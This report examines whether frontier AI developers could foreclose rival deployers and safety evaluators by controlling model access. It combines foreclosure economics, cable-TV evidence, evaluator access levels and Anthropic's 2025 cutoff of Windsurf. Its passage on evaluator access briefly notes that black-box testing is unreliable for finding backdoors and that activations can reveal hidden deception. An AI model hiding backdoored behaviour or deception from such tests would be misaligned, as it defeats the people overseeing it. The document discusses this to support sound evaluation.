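# Vertical foreclosure and access to frontier AI models: could developers deny rival deployers and safety evaluators the access they need?

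## Who controls access to a frontier model, and four ways of refusing it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, and only a few companies, the frontier developers, train and hold them. These companies sell other businesses the use of a model, and most also sell finished products that compete with what those businesses make. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a supplier in that position harms competition by denying rivals its input or supplying it on worse terms. A developer that controls access to its model could also shut out the people who check whether the model is safe, because nobody can test a model without some kind of access to it.

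The two roles conflict most plainly in coding tools. Windsurf, a startup, sold an assistant that writes and reviews software on request, and by default its users worked with a model from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic also sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses Windsurf as its main example because Anthropic cut off the startup's access in 2025, amid reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, might buy it. Windsurf could only send requests to the model and read the replies, for as long as Anthropic allowed it. It had no copy of the model and could not inspect its internals.

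Much more money is now at stake. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that businesses spent $24 billion on the developers' own coding agents in 2026, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Spending on all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, names Cursor, Cognition and Factory as the leaders of this independent group. On these figures, the independents' share of the market fell from roughly three quarters to under a third, even as their sales grew.

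### From weights to product

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and instead sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request over the network, the model runs on servers under the developer's terms, and the output comes back.

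A deployer is a company that builds a product on a model and offers it to users. It writes the model's standing instructions, connects the model to files and other software, designs what users see, and handles their complaints. Supplying the model is the upstream business, and selling products built on it is the downstream business. Ramzanali and Rajan place both in a longer "stack" of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They point out that a product such as ChatGPT combines two of those layers, an application and the underlying OpenAI model. An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or safety practices. Evaluators are not part of this chain of sales, but they still depend on the developer for access, and they usually need deeper access than deployers do.

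The simplest way for a deployer to get access to a model is to contract directly with the developer. The deployer opens an account, accepts the terms and pays for what it uses. The developer knows who the customer is and can close the account.

Customers can buy Claude through cloud resellers, but Anthropic's rules still apply. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry alongside Anthropic's own service. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to require that all inputs to its strongest models, and all outputs from them, be stored for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that this requirement covered every platform that offered those models. The resellers also have interests of their own, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer their own models and, as Ramzanali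 and Rajan note, have all invested billions in Anthropic.

A deployer can also sell only the software and have users supply their own access to the model. Each user opens an account with the developer, gets a key (a code that works like a password), and pastes it into the deployer's product. The developer then bills each user separately and has no single contract with the rival deployer to cancel, although its terms can still forbid users from using their keys in certain products.

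Open weights are the only route without a gatekeeper at the moment of use. The developer publishes the weights, and the deployer downloads them and runs the model on its own or rented machines. The developer cannot switch that copy off. However, Ramzanali and Rajan note that heavy users of some popular open models, including Meta's Llama, must sign a licence, and that a licence can also discriminate between customers.

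Businesses do use open models, which Menlo Ventures puts at 19% of enterprise usage and 4% of spending. Lower prices explain part of the gap. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), gives Menlo's averages as about $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. It also cites Menlo's example of the coding tool Cursor, which builds on a Chinese open model and uses infrastructure from Fireworks to run it. Few firms have gone that far, as only 10% of AI developers in the survey train a model further, and 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it.

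### How many suppliers there are

A refusal matters less if someone else sells a comparable model. In the newest figures, which Menlo Ventures published on 3 November 2026, Anthropic has 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which are the figures in Ramzanali and Rajan's paper. The combined share of all other companies fell from 12% to 5%.

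Menlo, which made these estimates, is an interested party because it invests in Anthropic, as its report discloses. According to Rojas, the firm combined a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers with its own bottom-up analysis of the market. Other surveys rank the companies differently. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an older survey from another venture capital firm, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending, with Anthropic and Google gaining on it. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports instead which company's platform businesses mainly use to run their AI agents. In August 2026, 53 of 162 businesses named OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic.

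Which company leads therefore depends on who is surveyed and what they are asked. All three surveys put the same three companies at the top, which matters more to a deployer that has just lost its supplier. The order can also change quickly. In Menlo's earlier data, OpenAI had half of API spending at the end of 2023.

### What the developer alone decides

Unless a model's weights are open, its developer decides who gets an account. In April 2026 Anthropic tightly controlled the release of its Mythos model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused it of "fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported.

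The developer also decides which version a customer gets, and when. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic says these let it share the model more broadly. A deployer that buys Fable can test how Fable behaves, but will find it much harder to work out how much of that behaviour comes from the model and how much from the safeguards, and so what would happen if a safeguard failed.

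Developers also control speed and volume. Every API account has limits on how much it can request in a given time, and a developer can raise or lower them for each customer. Ramzanali and Rajan compare an outright cut-off to a kill switch, and throttling (deliberately slowing the service) to a knob that is harder to detect. They accept that either can have legitimate uses, such as stopping spammers or criminals. A deployer cannot tell from outside whether overloaded servers or the developer's policy caused a slow week.

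Anthropic justified the 30-day rule for logs by saying that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. The rule affected customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic promised that its staff would read conversations only if they were flagged for serious harm or if the customer asked in writing, and that a tamper-proof record would show each time they did. A deployer that competes with Anthropic might still be uneasy, because the logs would show in detail how its product works.

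On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement for this rule, designed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the logs in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic had changed the terms for everyone at once, but it changed them again after working with large customers.

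### How much of the model an outsider can see

The developer's last decision is how much of the model's internals to reveal, and evaluators have standard terms for the options. Black-box access lets a tester question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

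Each step allows tests that the one before does not. To measure how often a model would give a dangerous answer, an evaluator with black-box access must ask the same question many times and count the dangerous answers. With the probabilities, it can estimate the rate more directly, from fewer samples. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. With the activations, the evaluator can look for internal signs of problems such as deception that never show in the text. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

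*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines this scale with time and information about the model, which evaluators also need. It proposes three access levels, each adding to the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including a version without safety training, the model's raw reasoning, and safety filters that the tester can turn off | Adds grey-box access: fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds white-box access: activations, gradients (the signals that steer training), fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines, the filters themselves |
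| Information | Standing instructions, topics in and out of the training data, how the safety filters work, brief statements about internal tests | Adds run-time settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

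The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI law, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. The levels help fill that gap. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to something more innovative. This is their own interpretation, and they relied on public information about the access companies provide, so private arrangements may go further.

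The publicly documented access that Charnock and colleagues found falls short even of AL1 in one respect. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outsider had tried white-box testing on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach. Deeper access carries a risk, because a tester can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's design. But a developer can let outsiders run white-box tools through an API or on its premises while keeping the weights on its servers.

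An ordinary paying customer has less access than any of the three levels provides. Even AL1 gives the tester a model without safety training and the ability to turn off filters, and a standard account provides neither. Charnock and colleagues treat testing the commercial product as equivalent to having no access before release, because the safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent a tester from collecting enough results to draw firm conclusions. They were writing about evaluators, but a deployer that wants to audit the model in its own product starts with the same limited access.

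### Four refusals

A developer with this much control can refuse access in four ways that matter here. They differ in who is refused and who is harmed, and a developer might use any of them because of security concerns or scarce computing capacity, without considering competitors.

Refusing the model to a rival deployer is the case competition economists know best. The developer closes the deployer's account, or keeps it open but supplies the model later, more slowly or at a higher price than it does to its own product team. The deployer loses an input it needs to sell anything. If it cannot find a good substitute, its users lose a product they had chosen, and other buyers may face higher prices or less choice.

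A developer can also keep supplying the model but withhold what the rival needs to audit it. Audit access covers the access, information and permission that a safety test requires, and a contract to resell a model's output need not include any of it. The deployer might have no fixed version to test, no view of what the safety filters did to a given request, and no results from the developer's own tests. The terms of service might also forbid attacking the model to find where it fails. Sales continue, at least at first, but the deployer cannot vouch for its product to a hospital or a bank, while the developer, which sells a competing product, holds the weights and the test reports. Users are also harmed by faults that nobody was in a position to find.

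Independent evaluators of the developer's own models are in a different position because they don't compete with anyone in the chain. A developer can refuse them access, or limit them to a few days of black-box access and keep some control over what they publish. This harms governments, the public and deployers, who rely on the evaluators' findings. Most deployers could not run such tests themselves. The harm would arise even if the developer had no downstream product.

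The remaining way to refuse access is to reserve the evaluators' time. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a developer could bind them with exclusive contracts, book them months ahead, or make them promise not to work for competitors. Rivals would then lack skilled labour, even if they had good access to a model. A rival developer might have to launch without a credible outside test or wait for one, and a rival deployer might find nobody to audit its product, leaving their users less well protected. A developer could ask for such terms in good faith, because evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, a concern Charnock and colleagues describe. Their proposed remedies, such as confidentiality agreements and limiting each evaluator to the information the job requires, would leave evaluators free to take other clients.

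## Vertical foreclosure: when refusing to supply a rival pays

A developer that refuses to supply a rival deployer loses the revenue from that deployer's requests, and the theory of foreclosure is mostly about what could make up for that loss. Fumagalli and Motta reserve the term "foreclosure" for integrated firms, those active both upstream and downstream, that dominate one of the two markets. Foreclosure is total when the firm refuses outright to sell the input, and partial when it continues to supply it on worse terms.

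Economists have disagreed for decades about how often refusing to supply a rival pays, as Riordan (2005) describes. In the 1950s and 1960s, many suspected integrated firms of extending monopoly from one market into the next. The Chicago School answered in the 1960s and 1970s that this theory had weak foundations and that integration usually makes firms more efficient. Later economists used game theory to look for conditions under which the earlier suspicion would be correct. The Chicago argument is still the place to start because the later theories mostly work by denying one of its premises.

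### The one-profit argument

Suppose a company owns an input that nobody else can make. Each unit costs $10 to produce. Buyers will pay $100 for the finished product, which takes one unit of the input. The company's own downstream business spends $40 turning the input into the product, and a rival can do the same work for $30.

If the owner refuses to supply the rival and sells alone, it earns $100 − $10 − $40 = $50 on each sale. If it supplies the rival at $70 instead, the rival's costs come to exactly $100, so the rival breaks even and the owner earns $70 − $10 = $60. The extra $10 is the rival's cost advantage, all of which the owner collects through the input price and would lose by refusing.

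If the rival is instead less efficient, with a downstream cost of $45, the owner could charge it at most $55 and would earn $45, so the owner would rather sell alone. Refusing then only keeps out a less efficient firm, and buyers pay $100 either way.

Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1981 that there is "only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production". Hart and Tirole (1990) quote this line in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* and then dispute it. In the Chicago view, the owner's control of the input already does the harm, and refusing to supply downstream rivals adds nothing to it.

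The example works only if four conditions hold. The owner must be a monopolist, with no alternative supplier of the input and no competing product that keeps the final price below what buyers would pay. The product must use the input in fixed proportions. The owner must be able to set a price that captures the rival's advantage. Finally, the rival's current sales must not affect who competes with the owner later.

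Whether the owner supplies its rival depends on the price of the input. At $60, the owner can supply the rival or sell alone and earn $50 either way. If the two firms bargain and split the $10 gain, the price is $65 and the owner earns $55, so it prefers to supply. If a regulator caps the price at $55, the owner would earn only $45 by supplying, so it will refuse, even though the rival is better at the work than the owner's own business.

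Fixed proportions matter because, without them, a rival that pays $70 for an input that costs $10 to make has a reason to use less of it, even if the substitute is worse. The input's owner then earns less profit than it hoped, and may earn more by taking over the downstream work itself, where it can use the input at its $10 cost. Buyers could end up better or worse off, because the wasteful substitution ends but rivals can no longer use it to avoid the high price.

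### Replies to the argument

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit by raising a competitor's costs, even if the competitor stays in business. The competitor will charge more or sell less, and the firm can then raise its own price or take some of the customers. This is safer than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss now and hopes to recover the money after its competitors have gone, because the gain can arrive at once. Thomas Krattenmaker and Salop turned the idea into a legal test in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986). They asked whether the conduct raises rivals' costs, and then separately whether it gives the firm power over the price buyers pay, because other competitors may keep that price down even after one rival's costs have risen.

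The premise in dispute here is that the owner has a true monopoly. In the worked example, buyers already pay their maximum of $100, so the owner has nothing to gain from raising the rival's price. If products built on other inputs held the price to $85, the owner could try to gain another $15 by making the rival more expensive.

Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop went further in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990). Suppose two suppliers make the same input and compete its price down to its cost of $10. One of them merges with a downstream firm and stops selling to that firm's rival. The other supplier no longer has to compete for the rival's business and can charge whatever the rival's next best option allows, say $25. The rival's costs have then gone up by $15 a unit, even though the merged firm has not raised its price to anyone.

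The merged firm has an incentive to start selling again, however, because its former competitor is charging $25 for something that costs $10, and the merged firm could win that business back at $24. Hart and Tirole criticize some earlier foreclosure models for simply assuming that an integrated supplier can commit not to undercut. A public policy against selling to competitors might provide that commitment, as might a technical design that makes it hard to resume sales. Without such a commitment, the theory is much weaker. The squeezed firm can also merge with the remaining supplier, which limits how far the price can rise.

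Hart and Tirole return to the monopolist and ask whether it can collect its one profit. Suppose each unit of the input costs the monopolist $10, two downstream firms turn it into identical products at no further cost, and the number of units buyers purchase is 130 minus the price in dollars. The largest profit available is $3,600, from selling 60 units at $70. The monopolist would like to sell each firm 30 units for $2,100, which is what those units sell for at $70 each.

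Once the first firm has agreed, though, the supplier can make an extra $225 by privately selling the second firm 45 units instead of 30. The retail price then falls to $55, and the first firm takes in only $1,650 from units it bought for $2,100. The first firm expects this, so it rejects the offer. The supplier no longer gains from selling extra units only when each firm buys 40, which gives a retail price of $50 and a total profit of $3,200.

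Merging with one of the two firms solves the supplier's problem. Any unit it sold to the outsider would now lower the price of its own product, so it sells the outsider nothing, puts 60 units on the market itself and earns the full $3,600. Buyers pay $70 instead of $50. There is still only one monopoly profit, but the supplier has to foreclose the outsider to get all of it. *Vertical Mergers and Market Foreclosure* (Comanor and Rey, 2004) treats this as a separate route to harm from collusion and raising rivals' costs, because integration lets the supplier exploit its existing monopoly power more fully.

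The problem gets worse as the number of downstream firms grows. With four firms in the same example, the price falls to $34 and total profit to $2,304, so a supplier with many competing customers has the most to gain from cutting them off. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) centers its account of access to a bottleneck input on this commitment problem and covers exclusive contracts as well as integration.

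This theory depends on private deals. If the supplier's offers are public, or if it can sign an exclusive contract that courts will enforce, it can restrict output without owning anything downstream. Hart and Tirole doubt that exclusive contracts usually achieve this, because one customer can't easily monitor what the supplier ships to another, third parties can resell the input, and courts have often been hostile to such contracts.

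The theory also does not always predict a complete refusal. If a second, less efficient supplier exists, the merged firm does best by selling the outsider the quantity that supplier would have sold it, at a slightly lower price than that supplier would have charged. The outsider stays in business but pays more than it did before the merger. Hart and Tirole also consider a case in which capacity is short. The merged firm then sends its scarce supplies to its own downstream business, and the outsider's profits may fall so far that it leaves the market. The first merger may therefore prompt another supplier to merge with the outsider to keep it in business.

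In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002), Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman explain why a monopolist might lose money today to protect its future profits. Their monopolist sells a main product that customers use together with a complementary one. A newcomer can make the complementary product now and the main product later, but entry is worthwhile only if its sales of both cover the fixed costs. By tying its two products together, the monopolist takes away the newcomer's early sales. The newcomer then has no reason to enter, and the monopolist keeps its monopoly in the main product.

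A refusal to supply can work in the same way if the rival might use its customers and revenue to start making the input itself. Suppose the owner in the earlier example, who earns $60 a unit by supplying the rival and $50 by selling alone, is deciding over two years. Refusing earns $100 in total. Supplying earns $60 in the first year and $60 in the second, unless the rival has by then learned to make the input, in which case competition cuts the second year's profit to $20. Refusal pays if the chance of that is greater than one half. Anyone can offer this explanation for any refusal, so to be convincing it needs evidence that the rival was moving towards making the input.

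### Ability, incentive and effect

Competition authorities need a procedure to tell these cases apart. The European Commission included one in its 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers, meaning mergers between firms that don't compete directly. The economists Kadner-Graziano and Moresi (2025), in *Response to the European Commission’s Targeted Consultation on Revising its Merger Guidelines*, point to the procedure's three parts: ability, incentive and effects.

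A supplier has the ability to foreclose if rivals need its input and cannot easily replace it. It has the incentive if it would gain more profit downstream than it gives up on the input. The effect is the change in competition, and so in what buyers get, once the rival loses its supply or pays more for it. A supplier could have both the ability and the incentive without harming competition, for example where plenty of other downstream firms don't use its input. Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts New Guidelines for Non-Horizontal Mergers* explains that foreclosure can harm competition even if rivals stay in the market.

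On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines to replace these. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that a single document replaces both the 2008 text and the 2004 guidelines on mergers between direct competitors, and applies to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027. Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026) also reports the adoption and the January start.

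The draft of 30 April 2026, circulated as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), kept the three steps. All of them must hold, though evidence for one often bears on the others. Besides refusing to sell, the possible methods it lists include lower quality, withheld information, restrictions on how products work together, late releases and preferential access. To have the ability to foreclose, a firm must have the technical means to do so and significant market power in at least one of the markets. It may still lack the ability if competitors can respond effectively and in time.

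Two passages of the draft would matter to any supplier that competes with its own customers. The Commission wrote that it was unlikely to rely much on contractual safeguards, because contracts are temporary and the parties can renegotiate them. It also treated a firm as worsening rivals' access if the firm gave only its own affiliates an improvement that rivals could reasonably have expected to get on equal terms without the merger.

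The draft was more lenient towards purchases of start-ups. The Commission would in principle clear the purchase of a start-up with a research project in a related market, even if the buyer had more than 40% of its own market. This would not apply if the buyer was the largest firm in its own market or a "gatekeeper" under the EU's law on large digital platforms.

Associazione Antitrust Italiana's *Response to the Commissions Public Consultation on the Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) objected that the draft kept the three steps in form but widened the last one. Harm to innovation, investment, expansion and competition between "ecosystems" could count as an effect under the draft, and the association thought this might make the step easier to prove.

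All of this is merger law. A company that builds its own downstream product has no merger to notify, and different legal tests apply to an ordinary refusal to supply. But such a company weighs the same costs and gains when it decides whether to supply a rival.

### How many customers have to switch

The incentive step comes down to where the rival's customers go. The diversion ratio, D, is the share of a refused rival's customers who move to the refusing supplier's own product. Before the refusal, the supplier earns an upstream margin of u dollars on each of the rival's customers. The refusal costs it that margin on every one of them. On the share D who switch to its own product, it earns u again, because that product uses the same input, and a downstream margin of d as well. Its profit per rival customer therefore changes by

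D × (u + d) − u

and refusal pays when

D > u / (u + d).

With u = $8 and d = $12, the threshold is 8/20, or 40%. If a quarter of the rival's customers switch, the supplier gives up $8 per customer and recovers 0.25 × $20 = $5, so it loses $3. If half of them switch, it recovers $10 and gains $2. Refusal becomes more profitable as the downstream margin rises and less profitable as the input margin rises.

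Kadner-Graziano and Moresi call this sort of profitability check "vertical arithmetic". Small changes in the circumstances can move the threshold a long way:

- Some customers may leave the rival for a third firm that buys the same input. The supplier keeps its $8 on those. If they make up 20% of the total, the threshold falls to 32%.
- The rival may find another supplier and keep half its customers. The supplier still needs 40% of the original number, so four out of five of those who leave would have to choose its product.
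- The supplier may be short of capacity. If it can sell whatever it withholds to unrelated buyers at a margin of $5, the threshold drops to 20%.

The condition describes total refusal, but partial foreclosure can be profitable when total refusal is not. Suppose an independent supplier earns a margin of $8 per customer and has already set its most profitable price, so that charging the rival $1 more would gain the supplier nothing. The increase would drive away one in nine of the rival's customers, so the supplier would collect an extra $1 from eight of them and lose $8 on the ninth. If the supplier also had a downstream product, and a quarter of the departing customers switched to it, the supplier would recover $20 on each customer who switched, or about 56 cents for every customer the rival started with. At this diversion ratio, a complete refusal loses $3 per customer, but a small price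 increase makes money.

A low input margin can make refusal look more profitable than it is. If u is only $2, the threshold is 2/14, or about 14%. But Kadner-Graziano and Moresi point out that the margin may be small because the supplier has competitors, in which case the refused rival will turn to one of them and few of its customers will switch.

They propose testing for this by multiplying the supplier's margin per unit by the rival's pass-through rate, the share of a cost increase that the rival adds to its own price. If the result is less than the rival's margin, competition already limits the input price, and the supplier could not get a higher one after a merger. In their example, the supplier earns $10 a unit, and the rival earns $60 a unit and passes on half of any cost increase. Half of $10 is $5, far below $60, so the supplier has no power to raise its price.

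The test is attractive because it needs only three numbers, but it assumes that the supplier posts a price per unit. It does not work where the firms bargain, or where customers pay a fixed fee on top of the unit price. A supplier that cannot charge more might also still raise a rival's costs by stopping supply altogether, as Ordover, Saloner and Salop described.

### What buyers gain from integration

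Integration can also lower prices, and the best-known reason is that it ends double mark-ups. Suppose demand is again 130 units minus the price and the input again costs $10, but there is only one downstream firm and the supplier charges a simple price per unit. The supplier's most profitable price is $70. The downstream firm adds its own margin and charges buyers $100, so it sells 30 units and the two companies earn $2,700 in total. If they merge, they charge buyers $70, sell 60 units and earn $3,600. Buyers pay $30 less per unit and the firms together earn $900 more, because each separate firm ignored how its margin reduced the other's sales.

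A merger raised the price from $50 to $70 in the earlier example but lowers it from $100 to $70 here, even though demand and costs are identical. The results differ because the two examples have different numbers of downstream firms and different kinds of contract. Hart and Tirole let their firms agree on a fixed fee as well as a unit price, which removes double mark-ups without a merger, so a merger in their model cannot lower the price by removing them.

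A vertical merger can also improve investment. A firm may hesitate to invest in something useful only to a single trading partner, since the partner can demand better terms once the money is spent. Joint ownership removes that fear. Hart and Tirole accept that authorities will find it hard to tell such a merger from one meant to foreclose rivals, because both kinds occur in markets with few competitors. They advise authorities to look hardest at mergers that involve large or unusually efficient firms, and at those where the merging firms previously did a lot of business with outsiders.

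An integrated supplier that keeps serving its rival may still compete with it less aggressively. With the margins used above, a new customer is worth $20 to the supplier, but one won from the rival is worth only $12, because the supplier was already earning $8 on that customer. It therefore has less reason to cut its price or improve its product. The economist Yongmin Chen identified this effect in 2001. Kadner-Graziano and Moresi call it the stakeholder effect and want the Commission to recognise it. If the effect is large enough, a merger that ends double mark-ups can still leave buyers worse off. So neither continued supply nor refusal is enough to show whether integration has done harm.

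### Evidence from other industries

The most detailed measurement comes from American television. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies regional sports channels, which carry local teams' games. Cable and satellite companies pay a monthly fee per subscriber for these channels, and some own channels that their competitors also want.

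From 2000 to 2010, the period Crawford and colleagues studied, federal "program access rules" required distributors that owned channels to offer them to rival distributors on non-discriminatory terms. The rules covered only channels that reached distributors by satellite. In Philadelphia and San Diego, cable companies sent their channels over land, so the rules didn't apply, and they withheld the channels from both satellite TV companies. Crawford and colleagues used these two exceptions to estimate how much weight an integrated channel gives to the profit its owner makes when a rival doesn't have the channel.

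They built a model of what households watch, which distributor they choose, how distributors set prices, and how the two sides bargain over fees. The data covered almost 7,000 combinations of local market and year. They estimated that when integrated companies set prices or chose which channels to carry, they counted only 79 cents of each dollar their partner stood to gain, but that their channels gave full weight to the benefits of denying a rival access.

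The researchers then simulated the 2007 market for 26 channels in three cases: no integration, integration under the access rules, and integration without the rules. The averages below are changes from the case without integration.

| | Integrated, with access rules | Integrated, without access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cable prices | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Cable systems' carriage of the channel | +9.4% | +8.6% |
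| Fees paid by rival distributors that still get the channel | −0.7% | +17.1% |
| Satellite companies' surplus | −2.2% | −3.2% |
| Consumer welfare | +1.5% | +1.3% |
| Total welfare | +0.7% | +0.6% |

Without the rules, owners withheld 4 of the 26 channels from rival distributors. Rivals kept the other 22 but paid about 18% more for them than they would have under the rules. Partial foreclosure was therefore much more common than total foreclosure, as expected from the arithmetic above.

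The refusals came where diversion was likely to be high. In all four cases, the channel's owner was a cable company whose network reached more than about 85% of the households in the channel's area. Households outside the network cannot switch to the cable company. In New York, Cablevision could serve only 42% of the households in the area of its MSG channel. In the simulation, it kept supplying the satellite companies, but at fees 22.4% higher than without integration.

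Even without the rules, households still gained about 39 cents a month on average, mostly because the end of double mark-ups lowered cable prices. But in the four markets where rivals lost the channel, Crawford and colleagues could not distinguish the average gain from zero, and their central estimates for Philadelphia and San Diego showed consumers worse off. Viewers did best when integration was combined with a duty to supply.

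These figures are less certain than they look in the table. The statistical range for the number of withheld channels is zero to nine. The estimated weight on harming rivals is a lower bound, because the researchers know only that it was large enough to explain what happened in Philadelphia and San Diego. They set it at 1.4 in the simulations. At 2, the average gain to consumers without the rules falls from 1.3% to 0.4%, and at 3 it becomes a small loss. The model also leaves out investment, so if losing channels made the satellite companies weaker competitors over the years, the results would not include that harm.

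An earlier review of evidence from many industries, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007), concluded firmly in favour of integration. It lists ten studies that looked for foreclosure, in industries including cement, railways, oil, steel and cable television. Six found it and four did not. One of the six compared wholesale petrol prices over time and found that refiners with their own stations charged independent rivals more.

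Evidence of foreclosure does not show that buyers were worse off, because the same integration may also have reduced costs. Only two of the ten studies, on iron ore and steel and on cable television, tried to weigh the harm from foreclosure against the efficiency gains, and both concluded that the gains were larger. Lafontaine and Slade call the evidence of harm weak at best, and stress that researchers had mostly picked industries already under suspicion. They also list 16 studies of other consequences, such as retail prices, costs and quality. None showed that consumers were worse off, though in three the effect was unclear.

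Forced separation has a poor record too. Several American states barred oil companies from running their own petrol stations, fearing that the companies would squeeze independent dealers. Three studies of these laws found higher prices, higher costs or shorter opening hours. When British brewers had to give up pubs, beer prices rose, probably because brewers and pubs now each added their own margin. Lafontaine and Slade conclude that authorities should have to show that a vertical arrangement is harmful before challenging it.

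That conclusion is stronger than ten studies can easily support, since only two of them measured the balance. Lafontaine and Slade themselves suspect that journals may prefer results that confirm a theory. Authorities also block some of the mergers they fear most, so the mergers researchers can observe may be milder than those a permissive regime would produce. Most of the research deals with prices and costs for fairly standard goods, such as petrol, cement and beer. It offers little guidance on Carlton and Waldman's case, in which the customer that loses its supply would otherwise have become a competing supplier.

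## Rival products cut off from models since 2025, and the reasons given

Frontier developers have a much shorter record of refusing to supply rivals than cable companies do. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool, and that August it withdrew OpenAI's access. In January 2026 it restricted a competing developer's use of Claude inside Cursor, another coding tool. In August 2026 OpenAI told Cursor that its supply would end, then reversed the decision before it took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly explained the Windsurf and Cursor decisions, so outsiders can compare the companies' stated reasons with their conduct.

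### Windsurf, June 2025

By the spring of 2025, Windsurf's annual revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. Early in May the press reported that the two companies had agreed, although neither had announced a deal. Anthropic supplied Windsurf with models but had also been competing with it since releasing Claude Code in February. Ramzanali and Rajan record that when a reporter asked Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, about competing with customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs".

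When Anthropic launched the Claude 4 models in May 2025, Windsurf could not offer them directly on the first day, although its competitors Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot could, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf's users had to use their own Anthropic keys, which they found more expensive and more complicated.

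On 3 June Windsurf announced that it was also losing nearly all its direct supply of the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ramzanali and Rajan put the notice at five days. Windsurf described it as "less than a week" in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, now hosts. The company could buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. So it withdrew the models from free and trial users, who could still use them with their own API keys, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had offered to pay for the full capacity.

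Anthropic cited limited computing capacity and OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf as its reasons. A spokesperson said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after Windsurf's announcement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) states that Kaplan confirmed the takeover reports were the main reason. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic was trying to relieve with new infrastructure from Amazon.

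OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and on 14 July Cognition bought the rest of the company. Cognition's chief executive wrote that day that Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Jeff Wang, who had taken over at Windsurf, said in the announcement video that "we're friends with Anthropic again", VentureBeat reported. By 16 July, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, six weeks after Windsurf had announced the cut.

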